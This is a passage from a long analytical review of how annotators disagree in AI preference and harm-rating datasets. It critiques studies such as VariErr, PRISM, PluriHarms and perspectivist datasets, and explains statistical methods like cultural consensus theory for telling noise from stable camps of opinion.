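| Fewest votes among the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Fewest endorsements from the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 |

The method in the second row trains a small model on all the labels and flags a label as suspicious if the model keeps giving it a low probability. GPT-4 did much better, but unlike the small model, it had access to the annotators' reasons. The best ranking, at 50.4 percent, sorted labels by the number of annotators who had chosen them and used the small model to break ties.

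Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that four trained annotators detect errors better than 100 crowd workers. But their definition of an error favors the four annotators. A label is not counted as an error if at least one annotator who chose it endorses their own reason for it, so a label has more chances to pass when more of the four chose it. Counting the four annotators' votes would therefore look like a fairly good way to detect errors even if popular labels were no more accurate than rare ones.

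The methods' mistakes matter to anyone who wants to clean preference data. When GPT-4 or a human measure ranked a valid label among the 100 most suspicious, the label nearly always came from an item with more than one valid label. Deleting GPT-4's top 100 would have removed 46 errors and about as many legitimate minority readings. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may do much better.

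### The same answer, scored twice

The VariErr annotators judged sentences that have little to do with values. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models that covers many value-laden subjects. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They asked each person to hold two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial where they live. Participants rated up to four models' answers to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn.

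Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so usually nobody else rated the same answers. The dataset therefore provides little evidence of how annotators disagree on a single prompt, but it sometimes includes more than one score from the same person for the same answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured the similarity of two prompts using software that represents each text as a list of numbers. Identical texts score 1, and the similarity threshold for PRISM was 0.9. They called two ratings by the same person inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent. Their appendix uses the same two thresholds but lists 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (55 percent).

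The larger set of pairs probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt. Four answers to an opening message form six pairs, so 8,011 conversations would supply up to about 48,000 pairs with identical prompts. An annotator who scores one answer 80 and a worse one 40 isn't being inconsistent. The finding that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of similar pairs seems to come from this larger set, so it is poor evidence of unstable preferences.

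Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 44 had exactly the same prompt, answer and model, which makes them a stricter and more convincing comparison. The two scores in each of these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read these cases and assigned each a cause.

| Cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
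| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as a misread task | 4 | An answer that merely repeats the user's question about the end of the world | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

An annotator's values don't explain why they would rate the same greeting terrible, mediocre and perfect on different occasions. There is also no obvious reason for one person to score an accurate explanation of geocaching rules 89 and then 15. Scores like these would be pure noise in a reward model's training data.

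The classification is less secure. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine a real preference about that kind of content. Their finding that all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk were non-attitudes follows almost directly from that definition. The scores alone don't show whether an annotator had no preference or wasn't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that different causes can produce the same behavior and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

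Some of the repeated ratings may not come from separate occasions, either. The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, so a second rating often came soon after the first. After the opening message, participants compared two answers from the same model, and the two could be identical. In one example, a participant gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply to a user's thanks for advice. Both copies may have been on the screen together. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50, which a slider left in the middle would produce.

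Since they read only inconsistent cases, we also don't know how many identical repeats received similar scores. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, but we don't know how many value-laden answers people rated twice, so we can't tell whether those ratings are more or less stable than ratings of greetings.

The follow-up study *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence over a longer period. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned to try new models without knowing which was which. One model had been tuned to the participant's own earlier ratings, and another to everyone's pooled ratings. If people had strong individual preferences that lasted two years, the personal version should have won clearly, but its advantage was small. Unstable preferences would explain this, but so would widely shared preferences, or a training method that captured too little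 from the roughly 46 ratings each person had given.

### The same request in different words

To study how changes of wording affect an annotator's ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for similar prompts, lowering the similarity threshold to 0.7. They found seven pairs and judged three of them equivalent. An annotator's two scores for an equivalent pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 percent of the time.

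| Pair that the researchers judged equivalent | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives; where its chief executive studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How a security researcher would look for an app's weaknesses; how a student of security testing would | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's boron controls and ignoring alarms; changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

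One annotator scored the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. The difference is hard to defend, since both prompts ask how to defeat a reactor's safety systems.

But three pairs are a small basis for a general figure, and the prompts within each pair aren't fully equivalent. The Goldman Sachs prompts ask different questions, though they are equally harmless. The first security prompt says the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, while the second asks for "detailed steps" and makes no such promise. Ghafouri and colleagues' rules treat an explicit safety purpose as a reason to rate a prompt less harmful, so an annotator who scored these two differently could have been applying the same standard to both. The average scores for the reactor prompts differ by 15 points, which suggests many annotators saw the first as worse, since random inconsistency would have moved scores in both directions.

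In four of the pairs, the prompts weren't meant to be equivalent, and the researchers had decided in advance which was more harmful. In 7.9 percent of annotators' ratings of these pairs, the other prompt scored more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A misread prompt or a reversed scale seems more likely here than an unusual moral view.

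### What filtering inconsistent annotators changes

The finding that 18.6 percent of majority verdicts on harm flip after filtering uses a different measure, which involves no repeated questions. AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, Ghafouri and colleagues computed

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance for random sets of their ratings

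The inconsistency score is based on the assumption that a person with stable views would rate prompts on the same theme alike. But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives every privacy prompt a 90 gets a score of 0 for that theme. One who gives minor intrusions a 20 and serious ones an 80 gets a much higher score, even if they would repeat every rating a month later. The score may therefore penalize annotators for distinguishing between more and less harmful prompts.

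This could help explain why annotators with low inconsistency scores rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. That figure is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as the shift caused by filtering. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

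The number of flipped verdicts is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if a majority scored it above 50. Compared with using all annotators, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11 percent. The two counts together would be close to the published 18.6 percent, so that figure may combine them. Some verdicts would probably also flip with a random half of the annotators, because a few votes can change the majority on a closely divided prompt, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

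Even if the published figure is right, it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people really think. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

One recommendation is to repeat 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats. This would identify unreliable annotators with few extra votes, but it wouldn't show which prompts are contested. That would require a second round of votes on each prompt suspected of being contested.

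### Unstable values and stable mistakes

Value-laden answers also received unstable scores. Four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and Ghafouri and colleagues classified three of them as constructed preferences and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. The neutral answer about Kanye could seem fair or evasive, and the annotator may have noticed a different quality each time. Because the annotator was scoring the answer rather than Kanye, they might have had a firm opinion of him throughout.

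People can also be unsure about the underlying question. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people hold a range of considerations on a political topic and answer from whichever come to mind. Someone who cares about both animal suffering and family traditions might condemn meat-eating on Monday and defend it on Thursday without making a mistake either time. If many annotators are torn this way, their repeated votes will look like guessing even though the question is contested, and a flag that requires stable votes would miss it. Letting annotators choose more than one answer, as the VariErr project did, would record some of this ambivalence directly.

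Stable votes don't show why annotators disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can apply their own meaning consistently for months, so asking again won't reveal that they are answering different questions. People who think "next Friday" means the day after tomorrow will probably think so again, and people who prefer short answers about bicycle gears will keep preferring them. Annotators who wrongly believe that Reno is east of Los Angeles will also repeat their answer, as will whole groups who share a false belief.

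Written reasons help with several of these cases. If an annotator explains that Nevada lies inland of California, a reviewer can check that on a map, and if one writes that the lunch is in two days, the reviewer can see how they read the date. Other people's judgments help too. In VariErr, annotators did not endorse 221 of their own 1,933 reasons, while 332 lacked endorsement from a majority of the other annotators.

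The wording of the review would matter a great deal for a contested question. If annotators had to say whether a colleague's vote on eating meat was correct, the review would become another majority vote. The VariErr annotators instead judged whether a reason made sense for its label, and a meat eater can accept that animal suffering is a sensible reason to oppose eating meat. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this procedure only on English inference items, so we don't yet know whether annotators would be as fair to reasons they find morally wrong.

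## Datasets that keep every annotator's label

Second votes and written reasons help only if a dataset records who gave each label. If it stores only the majority label, nobody can look for splits or camps among annotators, or check whether a dissenter was careless. Perspectivists want dataset builders to keep every label for this reason, and because they think some minority labels are as valid as the majority's.

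### The argument for separate labels

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this approach data perspectivism. Their main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In some tasks, several labels are valid for the same item.
2. Merging the labels into one removes valid labels that only a minority gave.
3. Dataset builders should therefore keep the labels separate, and models should learn from all of them.

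Arithmetic supports the claim about minorities. If 20 percent of people hold a view and five randomly chosen people vote, that view is the majority label about 6 percent of the time. With 25 people, the figure falls to 0.04 percent, so hiring more annotators makes the merged label less likely to reflect the minority.

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) add that engineers often confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but may know more than the others, for example because they belong to the community that a disputed word targets.

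Perspectivism, the view that several labels can be valid, holds for some questions and not others. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on political images, even strong perspectivists accept that factual tasks have a true answer. Reno is west of Los Angeles, so an annotator who says it is east is wrong even under perspectivism.

Basile and colleagues are less willing to make that distinction. They place all tasks on a spectrum according to how much people agree, and note that specialists who graded ovarian cancer slides had a kappa of only 0.25. But low agreement among specialists may just mean that the slides are hard to read. If four of ten pathologists grade a tumor differently from the other six, a doctor has a reason to order another test, but the disagreement isn't evidence that both grades are right. Basile and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting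 that researchers give more weight to the most reliable raters in such cases.

The wording of a question can also bring values into a factual judgment. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) in which people judged, for example, whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited, probably because a violation has consequences for the wearer.

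The conclusion recommends storing every annotator's label and training models to reproduce all of them. Storing the labels is easier to defend, because researchers can merge them later but can't recover them from a majority verdict. Training a model to reproduce them all is riskier, because a task with several valid answers usually has invalid ones too, and the model would learn a minority's mistakes along with its views, both of which merging removes.

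Basile and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect many people's judgments and then combine them into one label by voting or discussion. In the strong form, they keep all the labels through training and evaluation. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* changes the meaning of "weak" to include the belief that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it. The original distinction is only about procedure, so a team might merge labels because its product needs a single output, while accepting that other labels were valid.

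Some weak methods would remove contested items. Basile and colleagues list one that collects at least 12 labels per item and discards the item unless the majority is statistically significant. At the usual 5 percent level, significance requires at least 10 of 12 votes, so the method would discard a prompt about eating meat that split 8 to 4. With five votes, even a unanimous result would not be significant, because five people guessing between two answers all agree 6 percent of the time.

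### Many labels or many items

Datasets that keep every label differ greatly in design.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Whether a conversation with an AI is safe | 350 | 104 | About 103 |
| HS-Brexit | Whether a tweet is hate speech | 1,120 | 6 | 6 |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | Which moral values a tweet expresses | 35,108 | 23 | 3 to 8 |
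| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic | 18,778 | 506 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a response is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 4 to 6 |
| Paraphrase dataset | Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 4 |

DICES-350 is the closest of these datasets to the problem of flagging prompts for an assistant. Its annotators answered yes, unsure or no, and nearly everyone judged every conversation. The figures in the table exclude annotators whose work the dataset's makers considered poor. If a population were evenly divided, each side would get between about 40 and 60 percent of 103 votes 95 percent of the time. But the dataset covers only 350 conversations.

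MultiPICo has far more items but few votes on each. It contains short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages and records details such as each worker's age, gender and nationality. The average worker labeled about 186 exchanges. If each language had the same number of exchanges and they were assigned at random, two workers in the same language would have only about 17 in common, which makes it hard to tell whether they belong to the same camp.

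HS-Brexit was designed to contrast two groups of annotators. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them as Muslims or first- or second-generation immigrants to the UK, and the other three as researchers with a Western background. Three people are too few to represent a group. Even if strictness had nothing to do with background, the three strictest annotators would all come from the same group 10 percent of the time. The groups also differ in more than one way, since the Western annotators were all researchers.

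### Predicting the spread and predicting individuals

The Learning with Disagreements competitions test whether software can predict disagreement. The 2023 edition covered only subjective tasks, such as detecting hate speech. The organizers called training on merged labels "obviously inappropriate" for such tasks (*SemEval-2023 Task 11*, 2023). The next edition used MultiPICo, the sarcasm and paraphrase datasets, and the first-round labels from VariErr (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025).

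Teams could enter one or both of two tasks, which were to predict the spread of ratings for each item and to predict each annotator's rating. In one sarcasm item, someone called Steve says "hi!" and the response is "hi". Four annotators rated the response's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2 out of 6. The correct answer for the first task was half 1s, a quarter 2s and a quarter 3s. The second task required each annotator's rating, such as the 3 from A813.

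The table shows how much the best system reduced error compared with a simple baseline, which gave every item the most common spread or label from the training data.

| Dataset | Annotators | Error reduction, spread | Error reduction, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (MultiPICo) | 506 | 19% | 9% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 36% | 35% |
| Inference (VariErr) | 4 | 61% | 64% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 70% | 78% |

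Individual annotators' irony labels were the hardest to predict. The baseline predicted 68.4 percent of them correctly and the best system 71.1 percent. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the task hard, but the sarcasm dataset was easier even though it has more annotators and only about 37 ratings from each. A yes-or-no label may provide less information about a person than a rating on a scale, and MultiPICo's nine languages also make the task harder.

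Systems predicted the spread of labels better on irony, though still roughly. The score adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares. If annotators split 60 to 40 and a system predicts 80 to 20, the score is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The best system averaged 0.42, so its predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Much of that error may be unavoidable with about five votes per item. If 30 percent of people would call a reply ironic, a system that predicted 30 percent would still miss the actual share in a panel of five by 17 points on average.

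Systems can also predict the spread of labels by predicting each annotator's label and adding up the results, as the three best systems overall did. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels greatly helped systems built on large language models, but demographic details made almost no difference. One team using a smaller model did get better results by including annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

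The high scores on the last two datasets call for some caution. The same four people labeled every item, so systems had hundreds of examples from each person. The leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which can reveal the labels they support. In the inference data, systems also earned credit for predicting labels that annotators later withdrew.

The results show that disagreement can be predictable, but not that it reflects values, because none of the four tasks is mainly about moral or political values. An AI company would often want to know how people who never labeled anything would judge an answer. The results don't test this, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

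### How far demographic groups explain labels

In 2022, Sap and colleagues linked annotators' political and racial attitudes to how toxic they found a text, including text in African American English, as Xu and Jurgens recount. Because attitudes can vary widely within a demographic group, demographic details may not help predict how new annotators will label.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested directly whether a language model could learn the link between demographics and labels. They combined five datasets, including DICES-350, for a total of 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators in the United States. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B to predict each person's label from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

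When the model had already seen an annotator's labels on other texts, demographics improved its predictions somewhat, and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. For new annotators, none of these additions meaningfully improved on the text alone. An unfamiliar number can't help, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how demographic groups label texts.

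Orlikowski and colleagues explained why demographics had seemed useful for familiar annotators. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The gains were concentrated among annotators with unique profiles like this, and demographics brought no consistent improvement for the most common profiles.

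AI models that play demographic roles don't reproduce the missing variation either. Sarumi and colleagues had Llama 2 13B label the HS-Brexit tweets while playing individual annotators based on their descriptions. Agreement among these personas (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.58 to 0.81, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed, compared with 0.35 among the human annotators. The labels from the persona of a male Muslim migrant were most similar to those of two of the Western researchers. Llama 2 13B dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

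These results don't rule out group differences, because two groups can differ on average even when knowing a person's group does little to predict their individual labels. Fleisig and colleagues report that in one study of hate speech, race helped predict disagreement, but gender and education did not. People's opinions about whether toxic content online is a problem helped predict it a great deal.

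Differences between demographic groups can be large when a question concerns the groups themselves. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that asked whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) or treat everyone equally. Respondents split 49 to 48 percent overall, but 73 percent of Malays wanted to keep the privileges and 65 percent of East Malaysians favored equal treatment. A flag based on splits between demographic groups might therefore catch this kind of conflict but miss contested questions that divide people within each group.

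### Stable habits and unpopular views

Predicting individuals works better than predicting groups, but that doesn't show why individuals differ. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, whose annotators marked tweets for five kinds of moral value, such as care and loyalty. A model that ignored who was labeling had an F1 score of 62.6, and one with a separate component for each annotator scored 72.8. The F1 score measures accuracy on a scale up to 100 and penalizes both missed and false labels. Ren and colleagues conclude that differences between annotators are learnable features rather than noise.

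Part of the gain came from learning how readily each annotator used each label, which is simpler than learning their moral perspective. A version that learned only this scored about 67, which accounts for roughly two-fifths of the improvement. An annotator who often sees moral content in tweets may care deeply about morality, or may just read the instructions loosely. Some groups of annotators also had few or no tweets in common, so differences in the tweets they saw could have affected the comparison.

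In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They measured how often each annotator disagreed with others who labeled the same text, then compared this with the error in predicting that annotator's labels. The algorithms did worse on annotators who disagreed more. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement was associated with an increase in squared error of 2.5 percent of the squared length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25.

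There are at least two explanations. The algorithms may pull their predictions toward common opinions and so misrepresent people with unusual views. Or some of the dissenters may have been careless, in which case no algorithm could predict their labels well. Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge that invalid labels could affect how their results should be interpreted. They also found no significant sign that algorithms did better on people who had given more labels, which is surprising if the problem is too little data about unusual views. But they didn't test whether extra labels help specifically with frequent dissenters.

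### When random acceptance looks like pluralism

The same uncertainty affects *Hidden Consensus*, the Malaysian study in which three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing one winner per prompt hides other valid perspectives. But if annotators had accepted answers at random, the study would have found about as many prompts where a majority accepted more than one answer.

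The calculation starts from the acceptance rate of 64.9 percent (625 of 963 ratings). Suppose participants had made each decision independently and at random, with that probability of accepting.

- The chance that at least two of three people accept a given answer is 0.649³ + 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 = 0.717.
- The chance that at least two of a prompt's three answers win such a majority is 0.717³ + 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 = 0.805.

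Other results in the study are also close to what random acceptance predicts.

| Result | Found | Expected from random acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more answers that a majority accepted | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Cases in which one person accepted two or more of the three answers | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| Prompts with two or more answers that all three people accepted | 21.5% | 18.3% |

Chua and colleagues anticipated the objection that some participants accept almost anything. They found that people who accepted more answers were about as likely as others to choose answers with majority support (the correlation was −0.09). But the same would be true if people accepted answers at random. An answer one person accepts has a majority if at least one of the other two people accepts it, and under random acceptance that would happen 88 percent of the time, however many answers the first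 person accepts.

The participants didn't necessarily choose at random, since the counts would look much the same if they found most of the answers good enough. Chua and colleagues had asked three AI models to agree, disagree and take a balanced position, but on sensitive prompts the models sometimes gave similar, cautious answers. Accepting all three answers therefore didn't always mean accepting three rival positions. Chua and colleagues also told participants in the instructions that there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged them to accept more. Adding some factual prompts with clearly wrong answers would have shown whether participants rejected those answers.

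The written justifications could be better evidence, since participants gave a reason for each rating. Chua and colleagues published four examples. In one, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because they found it balanced and thought it offered realistic options. These reasons concern the quality of the answer and don't show that the participants held different values. Reading all the justifications systematically might reveal whether people accepted different answers because of different beliefs.

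Chua and colleagues give an example of such a reason, using the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. An annotator who chose 1963 might explain that Sabah and Sarawak weren't part of the earlier federation, which is a legitimate reason that a vote count couldn't reveal. The example is hypothetical, not taken from the participants' answers. It is also easier to handle than the question about eating meat, because each date is correct for a different event and an assistant can give both. Values matter mainly in deciding which event should count as Malaysia's independence.

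### How perspectivists answer the charge of keeping noise

Perspectivists generally accept that their datasets contain mistakes. Basile and colleagues write that some divergent labels may come from error, inattention or negligence. They call for models that separate such mistakes from real differences of perspective, and for theory that establishes when the two can be separated. Some statistical models are now designed to remove noisy labels while keeping the views of different groups.

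Fleisig and colleagues argue that projects can control quality without requiring annotators to agree. They suggest training annotators, checking how long they take, repeating questions, and including control items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree. If annotators must answer at least eight of ten two-way control items correctly, someone who guesses has about a 5 percent chance of passing, while someone who is right 95 percent of the time has about a 99 percent chance. This removes most careless annotators without penalizing anyone for an unusual opinion about eating meat.

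Control items are less useful against occasional slips by careful annotators, or against false beliefs about things the items don't cover. The people who choose the items also have to decide which disagreements are unreasonable. Fleisig and colleagues criticize other perspectivists for often not stating the limits of reasonable disagreement. In their example, annotators might reasonably label a painting of a bird "bird" or "painting" but not "cat". These limits are much harder to set for hate speech, because people disagree about what the term covers.

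They also recommend an "unsure" option and space for comments. An annotator could then report that "next Friday" has two meanings instead of picking one, and a project team could separate some ambiguous prompts from contested ones before counting votes.

Success in predicting individual annotators' labels also answers part of the charge. Random clicks can't be predicted from a person's earlier clicks, so if a model predicts labels better when given the annotator's identity, at least some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. But as with repeated votes, those differences can come from firm false beliefs as well as values, and a model trained to reproduce every label would learn the mistake about Reno as if it were a perspective.

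## Statistical models that look for stable camps

If a dataset records who gave each label, researchers can check whether the same people often vote the same way. Suppose six annotators compare two answers to each of four prompts, and every vote is 3 to 3. The table shows two ways this could happen. Annotators not listed for a prompt prefer the second answer.

| Prompt | With camps: who prefers the first answer | With changing sides: who prefers the first answer |
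|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| 2 | Dev, Eli, Fay | Ana, Dev, Eli |
| 3 | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ben, Dev, Fay |
| 4 | Dev, Eli, Fay | Cara, Eli, Fay |

The two columns differ in how often each pair of annotators agrees. With camps, six pairs always agree and nine never do, while with changing sides, twelve pairs agree on half the prompts and three never agree. This difference can't be seen by looking at one prompt at a time. It also doesn't show up in Krippendorff's alpha, which is −0.15 in both columns, or in the average agreement between two annotators, which is 40 percent in both.

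Six people can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, so if the sides changed at random, the same division would appear on all four prompts only once in 1,000 tries. In the right-hand column, three pairs never agree, which is unremarkable because chance alone would produce about two such pairs.

### Testing for one answer key

Anthropologists met a version of this problem decades ago. They asked people about local customs without knowing the right answers or how much each person knew. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, worked out how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement, a method now called cultural consensus theory. They assumed that one answer key applies to everyone and that people answer independently. Person i knows a share D_i of the answers and guesses among L options on the rest, so

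P(i is correct) = D_i + (1 − D_i) / L

P(i and j give the same answer) = D_i × D_j + (1 − D_i × D_j) / L

The second formula doesn't include the answer key, so researchers can use it without one. With two options, they estimate D_i × D_j by doubling the observed share of matching answers and subtracting 1. If Ana knows 80 percent of the answers and Ben knows 50 percent, their answers should match 70 percent of the time, and 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 = 0.8 × 0.5.

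The model can be tested because six people form 15 pairs but have only six values of D, so the data can fail to fit. Factor analysis gives each person a score, chosen so that the products of pairs of scores come as close as possible to the table of corrected matches. The *eigenvalue* measures how much of the table those scores account for. The procedure then finds a second set of scores for what is left over, with its own eigenvalue. If everyone shares an answer key, everyone's first score should be positive, and the first eigenvalue should be several times the second. A common rule of thumb is at least three times.

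The signs of the scores matter as much as the ratio. In the camp example, corrected matches are 1 within a camp and −1 between camps. Scores of 1 for Ana, Ben and Cara and −1 for the others reproduce that table perfectly, so the first eigenvalue is 6 and the second is 0. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, describes another common measure, the first eigenvalue as a share of the total, which would be 100 percent here. By both measures, two completely opposed camps look like a perfect consensus, and only the negative scores reveal the opposition. In the example with changing sides, the first three eigenvalues are all 2, which suggests neither a shared answer key nor two camps.

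Real camps agree about many things, which makes them harder to detect. Suppose two camps of equal size are each united, and they oppose each other on a share d of the items and agree on the rest. If d is below one half, all the first scores are positive, and the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is

(1 − d) / d

The ratio is exactly 3 when the camps disagree on 25 percent of the items. If they disagree on 10 percent, it is 9, and the data easily pass the test. A project whose annotators split into the same two camps on every contested prompt could therefore still conclude that they share one answer key.

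*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports a similar result with panels of AI personas. Four personas for each of 20 countries chose sides in 310 trolley-problem scenarios. All 20 panels passed the test, with a median ratio of 23.3, yet the four personas disagreed on only 8.9 percent of scenarios on average and on 24.2 percent in the most divided country. The test describes the whole set of items and doesn't identify the ones that divide people.

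Factual questions can also fail this test. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) gives the ratio for eight sets of judgments on questions with correct answers, which covered state capitals, art prices, trivia and skin lesions. Four of the eight are below 3, including 2.76 and 2.62 for two groups who answered questions about capitals. People who assume that the best-known city is the capital make the same mistakes, which probably makes them look like a camp.

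### What shared beliefs can get wrong

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71. Their estimates of how much each student knew correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, although the method never used the correct answers. It also recovered the correct answer to every question but one, which it got wrong because most students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton.

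They also reanalyzed interviews from a Guatemalan city, in which 24 people had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. The first factor accounted for 69 percent of the variance and the second for 8 percent, and everyone had a positive score on the first factor. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they need a hot or a cold remedy, the first two factors accounted for 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative scores on the first. The researchers analyzed the 12 people with positive scores separately to see whether there were two cultures, but that group didn't share an answer key either. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence of camps, because people may have no common beliefs on the subject.

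Passing the test doesn't make the shared beliefs true. Of the 24 people, 17 said that polio isn't contagious, but it spreads from person to person. The method classified every disease with more than 99.99 percent confidence, so it almost certainly classified polio as noncontagious. An anthropologist studying what people in the city believe can use that answer, but a company training a medical assistant needs the medically correct one.

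Later researchers have loosened the original assumptions. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of the model that allows several answer keys, which suits camps much better. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, proposed replacing the eigenvalue ratio with a measure of how much a model improves on a simple baseline. Romney and colleagues themselves advised against relying on the result for any single item, because they could not prove that the item belonged with the others.

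### Comparing groups chosen in advance

Researchers who know their annotators' backgrounds can check whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. *GRASP* (2023) reports a group association index, which divides agreement within the group by agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 suggests a camp.

Researchers need to compare a group's agreement among its own members with its agreement with outsiders. In one dataset, people over 50 from one region had an unusually high agreement score among themselves, 0.190, but they agreed relatively well with everybody. Their score with outsiders was 0.179, so the index was only 1.06. People aged 30 to 50 from another region scored 0.060 among themselves and 0.100 with outsiders, for an index of 0.60, so researchers could predict little about their votes from their shared background. None of the ten reported groups,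 which combine region with age or gender, had an index significantly above 1.

*NUTMEG* uses backgrounds to decide which labels to keep. It works like cultural consensus theory with a separate answer key for each group. Annotator j gives the group's true label with probability θ_j. Otherwise the annotator is "spamming", which covers honest mistakes as well as random clicking, and picks label a with probability ξ_j(a). Combining the two cases gives

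P(j gives item i the label a) = θ_j × [a is the true label of j's group] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(a)

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. The software estimates each annotator's reliability and each group's true labels together.

Suppose three annotators from a majority group call a comment inoffensive and two from a minority group call it offensive. Majority vote would record "inoffensive". If everyone has a θ of 0.8 and guesses evenly between the two labels when spamming, each annotator gives their group's true label 90 percent of the time. The odds that the minority group's true label is "offensive" are then 81 to 1, and NUTMEG keeps both labels. With only one minority annotator, the odds would be 9 to 1.

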